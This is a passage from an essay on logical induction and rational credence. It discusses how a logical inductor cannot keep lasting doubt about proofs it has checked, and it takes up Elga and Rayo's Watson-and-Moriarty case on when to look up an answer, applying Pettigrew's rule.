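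However, a logical inductor treats its deductive process as infallible. Once that process has proved that a digit is 7, the price of that answer tends to $1, and evidence about errors can't keep it lower permanently. A logical inductor therefore can't indefinitely keep the kind of doubt that Christensen has about a proof he has carefully checked but wouldn't bet his house on. A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic does always keep some doubt that the axioms are consistent, but this is different from doubting that they were applied correctly.

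### Whether to look at the answer

Logical induction also has no rule for when to investigate a question. Elga and Rayo describe a case where this matters. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds. Watson learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. On the standard Bayesian theory, he is already certain of the answer, so even the small effort of looking at the note would be a waste.

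If Watson is unsure of the answer, then by Pettigrew's rule he should look at the note, because the expected benefit far exceeds the effort. A logical inductor would only put a price on each possible answer. Watson could use those prices as the credences in Pettigrew's formula, but the formula needs sensible credences before noon, and logical induction guarantees them only in the long run. If today's price for a wrong answer were $1, the formula would imply that he shouldn't look at the note.
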